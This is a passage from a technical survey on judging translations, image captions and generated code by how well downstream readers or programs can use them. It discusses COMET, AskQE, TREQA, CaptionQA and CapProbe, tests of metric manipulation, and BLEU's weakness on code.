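To see how common each kind of mistake was, Moghe and colleagues examined 100 of COMET-DA's wrong predictions for each task, half of them missed breakdowns and half false alarms. All the missed breakdowns in dialogue tracking and 90% of those in parsing came from mistranslations, mostly of names. About half of the false alarms in parsing and question answering, and 73% of those in dialogue tracking, involved translations with no error at all, only different wording from the reference. (These shares leave out cases where the interpreter was at fault.)

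The tasks also differ in which errors matter. Omissions in dialogue often removed only pleasantries, so they did no harm. Grammatical errors rarely affected parsing or dialogue tracking, but they did affect question answering. When a question about how many extended metropolitan areas there are was translated with "how much are", the interpreter answered with their population. A wrong name inside the answer mattered less, because the interpreter located the answer from the words around it. A single score cannot weight the same error differently for each task, and COMET's weights come from the ratings of people who had no particular task in mind.

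### Why the same metric can rank systems

These results are consistent with the high correlations that learned metrics achieve when ranking whole translation systems, because averaging over many sentences removes most of the noise. Suppose system X's translations make the task fail 30% of the time and system Y's make it fail 40% of the time. The metric in the worked example would accept 65.0% of X's translations and 62.9% of Y's, so it would rank X higher about 84% of the time with 1,000 sentences from each system, and almost always with 10,000. An MCC of 0.21 is therefore enough to choose between systems with similar wording, even though the metric is nearly useless for deciding whether to pass on a single message.

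The gap persists in current metrics. *PEAR* (2026) tests twelve versions of learned metrics on translations from the 2024 WMT contest. They score 80 to 82 out of 100 for ranking whole systems and 57 to 58 for ranking translations of a single passage. The two scales are not identical, but improvements to the model hardly change the single-passage score.

Choosing a cutoff is another obstacle to judging single sentences. The best cutoff for COMET-DA averaged 0.21 for parsing, 0.30 for question answering and 0.58 for dialogue tracking, and for parsing it varied between language pairs with a standard deviation of 0.35. A developer would therefore need examples with known outcomes to set the cutoff for each task and language pair. Ranking needs no cutoff.

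### When the interpreter is at fault

Testing the interpreter on the original sentence first doesn't show that it can handle other, equally good wordings. One translation asked for "direct" flights from Montreal to Orlando where the original asked for "nonstop" flights, and the parser failed. Any English speaker would accept this translation, so a metric that gives it a high score rates the translation correctly but doesn't predict the parser's failure.

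Moghe and colleagues attribute 25% of the wrong predictions they examined to the interpreter in parsing, 20% in question answering and 5% in dialogue tracking. In the worked example, the metric makes 35 wrong predictions. If nine of them (about 25%) were good translations that the interpreter couldn't handle, counting those as working would raise the MCC from 0.21 to 0.39. If only two were (about 5%), it would rise to 0.24. So brittle interpreters may account for much of the poor result in parsing, but probably not in dialogue tracking, where the failures are better evidence against the metrics.

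Whether to correct for this depends on what the metric is for. A company predicting whether its assistant will fail needs to account for the assistant's quirks, but those quirks are noise when judging translation quality. Moghe and colleagues did not correct the labels because that would have required checking every example by hand.

The interpreters were also fairly old and specialised, and newer ones may cope better with unexpected wording. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control with eight multilingual language models. The models answered test questions in English and in DeepL translations into 20 European languages. Separately, four language models marked errors in the translations. When a model had answered a question correctly in English, at least one marked error in the translation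 lowered the model's chance of answering correctly by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on which model marked the errors. One Danish translation asked about a shorter stopping time instead of a shorter stopping distance, and a Slovenian one changed feet to metres in a calculation.

Translation errors still affected these newer interpreters, but the presence of an error was a weak predictor of failure. GPT-5.2, whose markings agreed best with those of professional translators, found errors in 62% of the translations, and the estimated drop was 9 points. That corresponds to an MCC of roughly 0.10 to 0.15 if the models answered between 70% and 90% of these questions correctly. Moghe and colleagues' main recommendation is that metrics should label errors instead of giving a score, but labels that only record whether there is an error seem to be no better than scores. Moghe and colleagues had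 in mind a classifier trained on just the kinds of errors that matter for a given application, which Thellmann and colleagues did not test.

Thellmann and colleagues also estimated that, without translation errors, the eight models would have scored about 1 to 4.6 points higher but their ranking would have stayed almost the same.

### AskQE

Questions can target what matters in a text more directly than a score can. If a reader of the translation would give different answers from a reader of the original, something important has probably changed. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *ASKQE*, developed this idea for people who can't read the translation, such as an English speaker deciding whether to pass on health advice that a program has translated into French. There is no reference in this situation. The method has five steps:

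1. One language model (GPT-4o) lists the facts in the English source, and a classifier discards any that contradict it.
2. Another (Llama-3 70B) writes questions based on the source and these facts, about three per passage.
3. Google Translate translates the French text back into English.
4. Llama-3 answers each question twice, from the source and from the back-translation.
5. A similarity measure compares the two answers, and the average over all questions is the score.

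AskQE uses back-translation only to check translations, whereas translation developers use it to produce training data. Moghe and colleagues had already found that comparing whole sentences with their round-trip translations predicts breakdowns poorly. AskQE compares only the answers, so rewording elsewhere in the sentence doesn't affect the result.

The similarity measure used to compare answers can still give a high score to a serious error. Suppose the answer to "How long should people wash their hands?" is "at least 20 seconds" in the source and "at least 20 minutes" in the back-translation. The two answers share three of their four words, so their F1 score (which combines precision and recall) is 0.75. A person comparing them would notice the error at once.

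Ki and colleagues first tested AskQE on planted errors. They had GPT-4o alter human translations of COVID-19 texts in five languages, with minor changes, such as misspellings and synonyms, and critical ones that omitted something or changed the meaning. Average F1 was 0.815 for misspelled translations and 0.496 for translations with a changed meaning. AskQE had trouble with changes in intensity, such as "very small" for "small".

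Real errors were much harder to separate. On biomedical translations in which professional translators had marked the errors, average F1 was 0.736 for translations without errors, 0.720 with minor errors, 0.700 with major errors and 0.688 with critical ones. F1 fell as the errors became more severe, but only by about 0.05 in total. Even for translations without errors, only 43% of the answer pairs matched exactly, because the round trip changes the wording.

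Ki and colleagues then simulated the decision to accept or reject a translation. The right decision was to reject any translation with a major or critical error. For each metric, they used a clustering method to split the scores into "accept" and "reject" groups.

| Method | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|
| AskQE, F1 between answers | 75.8 |
| AskQE, rejecting above five mismatched answers | 74.2 |
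| BERTScore between source and back-translation | 68.9 |
| AskQE, similarity of sentence vectors | 63.8 |
| xCOMET, single score | 63.8 |
| MetricX | 59.6 |
| AskQE, rejecting above one mismatched answer | 42.2 |

AskQE with F1 did best, 7 points ahead of the best existing metric. The rule in the row below it rejects only translations with more than five mismatched answers. The passages have 3.4 questions on average, so this rule must accept nearly every translation, yet it made the right decision 74.2% of the time. This suggests that about three quarters of the translations were acceptable, and that accepting all of them would have done almost as well as AskQE.

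The version of AskQE that compares sentence vectors correlated best with human judgments of single translations (Kendall correlation of 0.265), but its decision accuracy was 12 points lower than the F1 version's. Choosing a version by its correlation with ratings would have been a mistake for this use.

### People deciding with AskQE's answers

In *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), the same team replaced the simulation with 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each judged whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 advice were safe to share with a neighbour, first without help and then with one of four kinds of feedback. Five bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe and ten in need of review, so guessing would be right half the time.

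People made the right decision 76.5% of the time with a table of AskQE's questions and paired answers, compared with 71.6% with a plain back-translation, 69.3% with a language model's written assessment and 64.7% with errors highlighted in the Spanish text by xCOMET. The table was significantly better than the assessment and the highlights, but not significantly better than the back-translation. Much of AskQE's benefit may therefore come from back-translation, which is simpler and takes less computation than generating questions.

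People rated the written assessments as helpful as the table, at 4.39 out of 5, but the assessments led them to change a right decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, against 7.8% for the table. People were also generally better at recognising good translations than bad ones, although recognising bad ones matters more in health advice.

A back-translation can also hide an error. If a translator renders the bank of a river with the French word for a financial bank, translating it back may produce "bank" again, and every answer will match. Ki and colleagues argue that a good translation system is more likely to add errors on the way back than to hide them, so AskQE would tend to flag errors that the original translation doesn't contain. This is plausible for most errors, but not for mistranslations of words that are ambiguous in English.

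### Comprehension questions about paragraphs

Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?*, use questions to choose between translations of whole paragraphs. They argue that a translation is good if its readers can use the information as well as readers of the original can. Their method, TREQA, makes a language model the reader. Given a translation $\hat{y}$ and a trusted text $r$, which is either the source or a human reference, the score is

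$$\text{TREQA}(\hat{y}) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \rho\big(\text{QA}(\hat{y}, q),\ \text{QA}(r, q)\big)$$

where $Q$ is a set of generated questions, $\text{QA}(t, q)$ is the model's answer to question $q$ from text $t$, and $\rho$ is a learned measure of how well two answers agree. The questions are in English, and so are the translations, so no back-translation is needed. When there is no reference, the model answers from the foreign source.

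The main design choice is whether to show the competing translations to the model that writes the questions. Without them, its questions may miss the point where the translations differ. With them, it can target the differences, but it may also copy from the translations. Fernandes and colleagues found that the answers the model wrote along with its questions often came from whichever translation was first in the prompt. When they scored with these answers, TREQA's accuracy rose sharply if the better translation came first and fell below chance if the worse one did. They mostly fixed this by discarding those answers and having the model answer each question again from the trusted text alone.

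They tested TREQA on two collections of literary translation into English. One has 180 pairs of machine-translated paragraphs from six languages, and the other pairs Google Translate's output with a human translation of the same passage from a novel. Experts had said which translation in each pair they preferred. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each metric agreed with the experts. Guessing would score 50.

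| Metric | Paragraphs, with reference | Paragraphs, no reference | German novels | French novels | Russian novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 52.2 | | | | |
| COMET | 62.2 | 46.1 | 37.3 | 33.3 | 51.3 |
| xCOMET | 61.7 | 55.6 | 53.3 | 41.3 | 54.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet marking errors | | 51.1 | 62.0 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5 marking errors | | 55.0 | 55.3 | 44.0 | 55.3 |
| TREQA, GPT-4o | 59.4 | 43.9 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 54.0 |
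| The same, shown the translations | 65.0 | 56.7 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 56.0 |
| TREQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.3 | 56.1 | 44.7 | 42.7 | 52.7 |
| The same, shown the translations | 58.3 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 58.0 |
| TREQA, Qwen2.5 | 64.4 | 57.8 | 44.7 | 43.3 | 57.3 |
| The same, shown the translations | 64.4 | 46.7 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 58.7 |

(The novels have no separate reference, and for the columns without one COMET's row gives its reference-free version.)

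With a reference, the best of six versions of TREQA scores 65.0%, against 62.2% for COMET, a difference of five pairs out of 180. Without a reference, TREQA leads by four pairs, 57.8% to 55.6%. On the novels, asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mark errors beat every version of TREQA in all three languages. Fernandes and colleagues' description of TREQA as competitive with existing metrics is fair, especially since it needs no training on human ratings, but these results don't show that it is better.

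TREQA is also unstable. Small differences in the graphics processor's calculations could change the set of questions, even at settings meant to make a language model's output repeatable. In one of five runs with random sampling, TREQA agreed with the experts on nearly 70% of the paragraphs. Showing the model the translations made results more stable for the largest Qwen model but less accurate for a smaller one. Averaging over several sets of questions could reduce this instability, but it would multiply the computation needed.

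Fernandes and colleagues also read cases where TREQA disagreed with the experts. Some questions repeated an error from one of the translations or asked about something both translations got wrong. Sometimes the passage did not support the model's answer. In other cases the experts' preference was unclear.

Expert preference is also an odd standard for judging a comprehension test. Readers of a novel care about rhythm and tone, and two translations can support the same answers even when one is much better written. TREQA may therefore measure how well a translation informs its readers better or worse than these results suggest. Having people read the translations and answer the questions would show which.

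### Counting people and negotiating in translation

Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, returned to testing translations by having people use them. They had four models translate 360 short English stories into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, and native speakers then counted the people in each translated story. Each original story was about one person, so the correct count was always one.

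The task is artificial, but the error is serious in practice. Mohammed and colleagues cite news reports of rejected asylum applications in which "I" had become "we", so one applicant appeared to be several. In the stories, a translation that switches from "her" to "his" halfway through can make a reader think a second person has appeared, even when each sentence looks fine on its own.

The table compares the share of correct counts with scores from COMET-QE, which needs no reference.

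| Translation model | COMET-QE: Arabic, Russian, Romanian | Correct counts (%): Arabic, Russian, Romanian |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2, 80.5, 80.4 | 68.6, 84.7, 79.4 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 80.1, 83.4, 85.0 | 75.0, 80.6, 81.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.0, 83.2, 85.4 | 87.2, 88.6, 88.1 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 81.0, 83.7, 85.6 | 76.9, 80.6, 77.8 |

EuroLLM has the highest COMET-QE score in all three languages, but readers counted correctly 8 to 10 points more often with Gemma's translations. In Russian, Llama has the lowest COMET-QE score and the second-best count. The metric ranks whole systems incorrectly for this task, and a larger test set would not help, because the metric is mostly insensitive to the one property that decides the task. People did the counting, so a brittle program cannot explain the result. However, the volunteers came from the researchers' own group, and language conventions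 may have affected some counts, since Arabic speakers may use a masculine job title for a woman.

Mohammed and colleagues first tried language models as the readers, but the counts changed with the wording of the prompt. AskQE and TREQA may have the same problem, since both depend on a language model's answers.

People who rate translations can also overlook this kind of problem. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares sets of translated documents that differ in discourse, meaning how their sentences fit together. Average human ratings of the sets were equivalent to within three points, and automatic scores barely differed either. The metrics designed for whole documents showed the largest differences, but in the wrong direction. A metric trained on human ratings can't be expected to measure discourse if the ratings don't reflect it.

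Mohammed and colleagues studied a longer interaction using a version of the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate and then move their armies, each trying to maximise its own country's welfare. One language model played all seven countries. Four negotiated in English and three in German, French or Arabic, and one of five models translated the messages between the groups. Over 75 games, COMET-QE scores correlated only weakly with how often the players' orders failed or clashed.

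The reasons were similar to those in the flight and taxi examples. The translation models often added a preface such as "here is the translation". Models that did this more often had lower COMET-QE scores (a correlation of −0.93), but the prefaces had almost no relation to failed orders (0.03). Translating "disarmament" as "armament" had almost no relation to COMET-QE (0.08), but it went with more conflicts between armies (0.34). This mistranslation occurred only 46 times, and the figures are correlations across different languages and translation models, so they don't prove that it caused the conflicts.

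COMET-QE was the only metric in both experiments. Running AskQE or TREQA on the same stories would be a good test of whether question-based metrics do better. A switch from "her" to "his" changes the answer to "How many people does the story mention?", so these metrics could detect the error, but only if the generated questions included that one.

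## Captions read in place of the image

Many programs, such as a shop's search engine or a robot's memory, can store a caption for each picture and work from the caption alone. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a caption substitutes for the image. A captioning model describes an image, and a language model that cannot see the image, called the interpreter, answers questions about it from the caption. The more questions the interpreter gets right, the higher the caption scores. AskQE and TREQA check translations in a similar way, but CaptionQA can also use the image to measure how well the questions can be answered without a caption.

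### Building questions from a taxonomy

CaptionQA covers photographs, documents, online shopping pages and embodied AI (scenes that a robot might have to act in). For each domain, Yang and colleagues made a taxonomy, a two-level list of the information that a program might need. GPT-5 drafted the lists and human experts revised them. The list for photographs has categories such as attributes and spatial relations, with subcategories such as colour and distance. The list for robot scenes includes whether an object can be grasped. Together, the four lists have 25 categories and 69 subcategories.

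Building the questions takes four steps:

1. For each image and each entry in the taxonomy, three OpenAI models write multiple-choice questions, or nothing if the entry doesn't apply.
2. Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only language model, answers each question ten times without the image, with the options in random order. The pipeline discards questions that it gets right noticeably more often than chance.
3. A program groups near-identical questions about the same image and keeps one from each group.
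4. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the remaining questions while looking at the image. If both choose the intended answer, the question stays. People correct or remove the rest, which are fewer than one in ten.

This left 33,027 questions on 657 images, about 50 per image. In samples of 50 questions per domain, 86–88% had a correct answer key before the last step and 95–100% had one after it.

The blind test in step 2 removes questions that the interpreter can answer from general knowledge, without a caption. For example, "red" is a good guess for the colour of a fire engine. The test uses Qwen2.5-72B, which is also the interpreter in the main experiments, so an interpreter with more general knowledge might still guess some of the remaining answers.

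### Credit for questions the caption leaves open

Every question except the yes/no ones has an extra option, "Cannot answer from the caption". For a question with $K$ ordinary options, the score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the interpreter picks the right answer} \\ 0 & \text{if it picks a wrong answer} \\ \frac{1}{K} + 0.05 & \text{if it picks "Cannot answer"} \end{cases}$$

With four options, abstaining scores 0.30 and a random guess scores 0.25 on average. Yang and colleagues intend this rule to favour a caption that leaves something out over one that gets it wrong, but it does so only weakly. Suppose a captioner can't make out 100 details that the questions cover. If it leaves them all out, it scores 30 points. If it states its best guess for each and half the guesses are right, it scores 50, and the caption contains 50 false statements. Guessing scores higher than abstaining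 whenever more than 30% of the guesses are right. An evaluator who wants to raise that threshold to 80% could give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −4 for a wrong answer.

The rule also means that a useless caption scores about 30 out of 100. Given Mistral Small's captions, the interpreter declined to answer 97.9% of the questions about documents, but Mistral Small still scored 30.8. The largest InternVL3 model scored 34.2, but its run probably failed for technical reasons, since two smaller versions scored about 75.

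### How much accuracy falls from image to caption

Yang and colleagues tested 24 captioners with four prompts. With the prompt they recommend, "Describe this image in detail", GPT-5 scored 90.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash 89.6 and Qwen3-VL, the best model with downloadable weights, 87.0. These models date from 2025, but newer ones score about the same. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) report CaptionQA scores of 89.2 for GPT-5.4 and 90.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in *BalCapRL*.

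Yang and colleagues also had seven captioners answer the questions themselves from the image. The table gives accuracy without credit for abstaining. The accuracy from the image is the accuracy from the caption plus the published gap between the two.

| Captioner | From the image (%) | From its caption (%) | Gap | Gap, shopping pages | Gap, robot scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.9 | 88.7 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
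| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.7 | 87.0 | 10.7 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 95.7 | 84.7 | 11.0 | 4.9 | 17.0 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 95.3 | 74.6 | 20.7 | 14.5 | 27.5 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 94.8 | 80.7 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 24.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0 | 73.6 | 16.4 | 8.8 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 88.9 | 56.4 | 32.4 | 25.0 | 41.8 |

The two accuracy columns rank the models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96. The captions mainly change the distances between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision are about one point apart when they see the image and 17 points apart when the interpreter has only their captions. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 32% for models that are nearly identical on image questions. The 32 points separate GPT-5 from LLaVA-OneVision, which are nine points apart on images.)

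A likely reason is that a question about an image directs the model to one detail, while a captioner has to decide what to mention without knowing the question. Yang and colleagues argue that standard visual question-answering benchmarks such as MMBench would therefore give similar scores to some of these models even though their captions differ greatly in usefulness. This is plausible, but they measured image accuracy on CaptionQA's own questions and don't report MMBench scores for the same models.

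### Where other caption scores disagree

CIDEr is a poor measure of long captions. *CapArena* (2025) compares metrics with people's choices between two detailed captions of the same image. CIDEr gave the caption people preferred the higher score in about 38% of pairs, and its ranking of the captioners correlated negatively with the human ranking. For long video captions, *TimeChat-Captioner* (2026) reports that CIDEr matched human judgments on 47.5% of 122 pairs, close to chance. Newer metrics trained on human ratings tend to give a high score to a fluent caption that gets the animal, the action or the number of people wrong, according to *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026).

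CaptionQA does not score its captions with any of these metrics, but Ye and colleagues at Apple scored 13 captioners with CaptionQA and two other measures. DCScore is based on whether a caption's claims are correct and how much of a reference caption they cover. The CapArena score reflects how often a captioner wins pairwise comparisons. The table shows six of the 13 captioners.

| Captioner | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average caption length |
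|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.8 | 90.0 | 79.8 | 362 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.5 | 89.2 | 82.2 | 220 |
| GPT-4o | 45.8 | 78.7 | 10.3 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| The same, trained with CapRL | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
| The same, trained with BalCapRL | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 |

*CapRL* (2025) uses this kind of test to train a captioner, rewarding it more when a text-only model answers questions correctly from its caption. After training on questions like CaptionQA's, a small model overtook GPT-4o on CaptionQA, but it lost more pairwise comparisons than before training and its captions became three times as long. The CaptionQA and CapArena rankings of the other 12 captioners have a Spearman correlation of 0.94, calculated from the published scores. Adding the CapRL-trained model lowers the correlation to 0.80.

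### Running an in-context evaluation

The evaluator first has to decide who will use the text and for what, because this determines the interpreter and the task. Yang and colleagues expected the user to be a program, so they compared four language models as interpreters. They measured how often each model abstained without a caption, how accurately it answered from a fixed set of captions, how much its results varied between runs, and how fast it was. They chose Qwen2.5-72B, which abstained on 92.6% of questions without a caption and whose results varied by only 0.02 points between runs. GPT-5 was slightly more accurate but about a hundred times slower.

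The test needs a baseline that measures how well the interpreter does without a useful caption. The simplest baseline is to give it no caption. *BLUEX Revisited* (2025), which tests language models on Brazilian university entrance exams, gives them each question without an image or caption, with a caption written without sight of the question, and with a caption written for that question. The first condition shows how much the model can do from the question and its own knowledge. Another useful baseline is a caption of a different image, similar in length and style to the real caption but with the wrong content.

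The ceiling is the interpreter's result with the best available source, such as the image or a careful human description. With both, one can express a caption's usefulness as the share of the possible gain that it achieves:

$$U = \frac{a_{\text{caption}} - a_{\text{floor}}}{a_{\text{image}} - a_{\text{floor}}}$$

where $a$ is accuracy. CaptionQA doesn't report accuracy without a caption, but the nearly useless captions from Mistral Small are a reasonable stand-in, with an average accuracy of 8.6%. On this basis, $U$ is 0.90 for GPT-5, 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.60 for LLaVA-OneVision.

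CaptionQA's ceiling has two flaws. First, nine tenths of the questions are ones GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already answered as intended from the image, so these two models were bound to score close to 100% on images. Second, each captioner answers from the image but Qwen2.5-72B answers from the captions, so the gap between image and caption scores includes any mistakes Qwen makes in reading the captions. A fairer comparison would give the same model the image in one run and the caption in another.

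### Changing the interpreter

A ranking that holds with only one interpreter may reflect that interpreter's tendencies. Yang and colleagues write that any strong language model could replace Qwen2.5-72B, but they don't report the ranking with a different one. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) also uses a fixed interpreter to evaluate captions on CaptionQA and four other sets of image questions, and the *OmniFysics-Captioner Technical Report* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 as a fixed interpreter for video captions.

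*CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did change the interpreter, scoring the three best captioners with three different ones. Its benchmark has 25,650 questions on 346 images, or about 74 per image. Each question is about one region, such as an object or part of the background. The table gives the percentage of questions that each interpreter answered correctly from the captions.

| Captioner | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
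|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 43.3 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63.1 | 38.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 61.9 | 38.1 | 73.1 |

The order stayed the same, but the scores changed by up to 36 points. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to how readily each interpreter abstains. Qwen3-32B abstained on 26% of the questions when given Gemini's captions. Guessing at random among the four options on those questions would have raised its score from 68.7% to about 75.3%, closing 70% of the gap to Llama's score. Measuring a floor separately for each interpreter would have revealed this effect of abstention.

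Three captioners are too few to establish that rankings don't depend on the interpreter, especially since all three write long captions. A harder test would include GPT-5.5, which writes short captions and came 12th of 13 with Qwen3-32B.

### How many items

Yang and colleagues found that ranking models on a random tenth of the images gives a ranking that correlates above 0.95 with the ranking on all of them. They conclude that CaptionQA has about ten times as much data as it needs. That is true for ordering models whose scores range from 34 to 90, but distinguishing models with similar scores takes many more items.

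Answers about the same image tend to be right or wrong together because they all rely on one caption. If the correlation between answers about the same image is 0.05, the 33,027 questions carry about as much information as 9,500 independent ones. The 95% margin of error on the difference between two captioners with accuracies near 88% is then about 0.9 points, or somewhat less because both are tested on the same questions. GPT-5's accuracy is 0.8 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, so this lead could be due to chance. Adding images would reduce the margin more than adding questions per image.

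### Does the test reward length?

A longer caption is more likely to contain the answer to a question. In CapProbe, the Spearman correlation between a captioner's average caption length and its score is 0.86 across the 13 models, calculated from the published figures. When the interpreter, which answers questions from the captions, gave an answer, it was right 93% to 94% of the time for every captioner. But the share of questions it could answer ranged from 36% with GPT-4o's captions, which averaged 173 tokens, to 74% with Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which averaged 561.

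Length alone doesn't raise the score, though. Yang and colleagues' four prompts produced captions of about 22, 356, 510 and 650 words. Accuracy rose by about 34 points from 22 to 356 words and by only 0.4 from 356 to 510, then fell by nearly 11 at 650. The prompt for the longest captions listed the whole taxonomy, and models tended to fill it in like a form instead of describing the image.

Huang and colleagues also report density, which is accuracy per thousand tokens. This penalises padding but favours short captions. GPT-4o has the highest average density of the 13, although the interpreter answered only about a third of the questions correctly from its captions. Reporting accuracy at several fixed lengths would probably be more informative.

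Caption length matters more when the test is used as a training reward. In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) shuffle the answer options and average over several questions to reduce the interpreter's biases. They also penalise length, but only above 2,048 tokens, which is far longer than the captions in Ye and colleagues' table, so the penalty would not have stopped a captioner from tripling its length to about 400.

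Ye and colleagues' method, BalCapRL, rewards correct claims, coverage of a reference caption and good writing. It gives no writing reward if the caption is much longer or shorter than the reference, and it counts a claim only if it describes something a person could point to in the image. BalCapRL gained 5 points on CaptionQA, compared with 12.6 for CapRL, but it gained 30 on CapArena, where CapRL lost 17. CapRL is the better choice if the captions are for a program like CaptionQA's interpreter.

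### What people would make of the same caption

An interpreter may also repair errors that would confuse a person. It can pick facts out of a repetitive or badly organised caption, and the answer options make this easier. Someone who relies on a caption because they can't see the picture doesn't have these options.

Yang and colleagues reply that captions increasingly go to language models, so the right thing to measure is what a language model can recover from them. They also argue that if the interpreter gets the answer by using general knowledge to fill a gap in the caption, the complete system has still worked. This is a good defence when the interpreter in the test resembles the program that will use the captions. They did not test people as interpreters, though, so the defence doesn't show which captions are best for people.

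Scores also depend on which questions are asked. One of the hardest questions in CaptionQA is whether the umbrella-like canopy above a scooter is open or closed, and no model's caption led to the right answer. Few caption writers would mention this detail, but the question counts as much as any other. The mix of questions can also change how models rank. Claude Sonnet 4.5 outscores InternVL3.5 38B on documents, 83 to 79, but trails it on robot scenes, 67 to 75.

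The taxonomy at least makes these choices visible, and anyone who disagrees can write another. Yang and colleagues estimate that a new domain with about 150 images takes an expert a day and costs $40 to $60 in model fees. But models write most of the questions and may favour captions like their own. In CapProbe, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the image regions on which the questions are based, and it also ranked first. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing with questions from other models. GPT-5.5 also wrote some of CapProbe's questions but ranked second to last, so helping to write the questions does not guarantee a good result.

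### Two checks on a score

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, propose two checks for any automatic score. The score should fall when someone removes information that matters for the task, and it should not rise when someone changes the text without adding any such information. They applied these checks to metrics that compare a text with a reference, using peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions.

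Some tests removed information from a text by deleting every other sentence, shortening it drastically, replacing it with a text from another task, reversing its verdict, or having a model rewrite it from weak evidence, such as a news story's headline and first paragraph. A metric missed one of these tests if its average score did not fall significantly. Other tests manipulated the texts by adding the same empty sentences to all of them, rephrasing them, or making their opinions more positive, negative, hedged or extreme. A metric failed one of these tests if its average score rose significantly. The correlations in the table are with human ratings of summaries.

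| Metric | Correlation with people | Removals missed (of 37) | Manipulations failed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.48 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.45 | 4 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.45 | 10 | 26 |
| Claims compared with two references | 0.21 | 3 | 0 |
| Whole texts compared with two references | 0.14 | 15 | 0 |

The language model judges agreed best with people but were easy to manipulate. When a model rewrote medical answers from weak evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the rewrites to the originals by more than one standard deviation.

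The metrics in the last two rows estimate how much information the text shares with its reference. They rely on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If $X$ is the text, $Y$ the reference and $\sigma$ any rewriting done without access to the reference or to further information about the task, then

$$I(\sigma(X); Y) \le I(X; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one text reveals about the other. The claim-based metric splits the reference into single claims and has a language model judge whether the text supports them. It does the same with a reference from an unrelated task and subtracts the second result from the first. If the text is a summary of a report about a flood, a remark that many people suffered would also fit a reference about an earthquake, so it earns nothing. A statement that the river rose four metres supports only the right reference.

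A metric has to pass both checks for its scores to mean much, because one that gave every text the same score would never fail a manipulation test but would miss every removal. The metric that compares whole texts is somewhat insensitive in this way, since it failed no manipulation tests but missed 15 removals.

The manipulation check needs some care with in-context evaluation. Xu and colleagues count a higher score after rephrasing as a failure, but rephrasing can make a text easier to use, and a task-based score should then rise. Adding empty sentences is a cleaner test. For captions, another test is to add confident guesses about details the captioner could not see. These would raise the CaptionQA score whenever more than 30% of them were right.

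Xu and colleagues also point out that a fixed list of manipulations can miss those a system would find by optimising against the score. Training a captioner on question answering, as CapRL does, is close to such a search. In that training, longer captions raised the score. Part of the gain probably came from more real information in the captions, because DCScore also rose, by 5.3 points.

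## Program code: text overlap and test results

An evaluator can run generated code on inputs with known answers and see within seconds whether it works, without recruiting volunteers or relying on a language model to interpret it. But someone first has to write the problems and the tests, and for years many researchers instead scored generated code by its overlap with a reference program.

### One changed character

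Suppose the task is to add up a list of prices. The first function below is the human-written reference and the second is a generator's attempt.

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        result += p
    return result
```

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        result -= p
    return result
```

The functions differ in one character. Given the prices 2 and 3, the first returns 5 and the second returns −5. If every name, number and symbol counts as a word, the second function matches the reference on 18 of 19 words, 16 of 18 two-word sequences, 14 of 17 three-word sequences and 12 of 16 four-word sequences, so its BLEU score is 0.85.

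A programmer could also solve the task with Python's built-in addition function, replacing everything after the first line with `return sum(prices)`. That version has a BLEU score of 0.24, partly because the brevity penalty halves it.

### BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs

Generated programs show the same mismatch. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python, and HumanEval, a set of 164 problems to test it on. Each problem gives a function's first line and a description of what the function should do. An average of 7.7 unit tests per problem run the function on particular inputs and check the outputs. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex had been trained on public code, which already contains solutions to many existing exercises.

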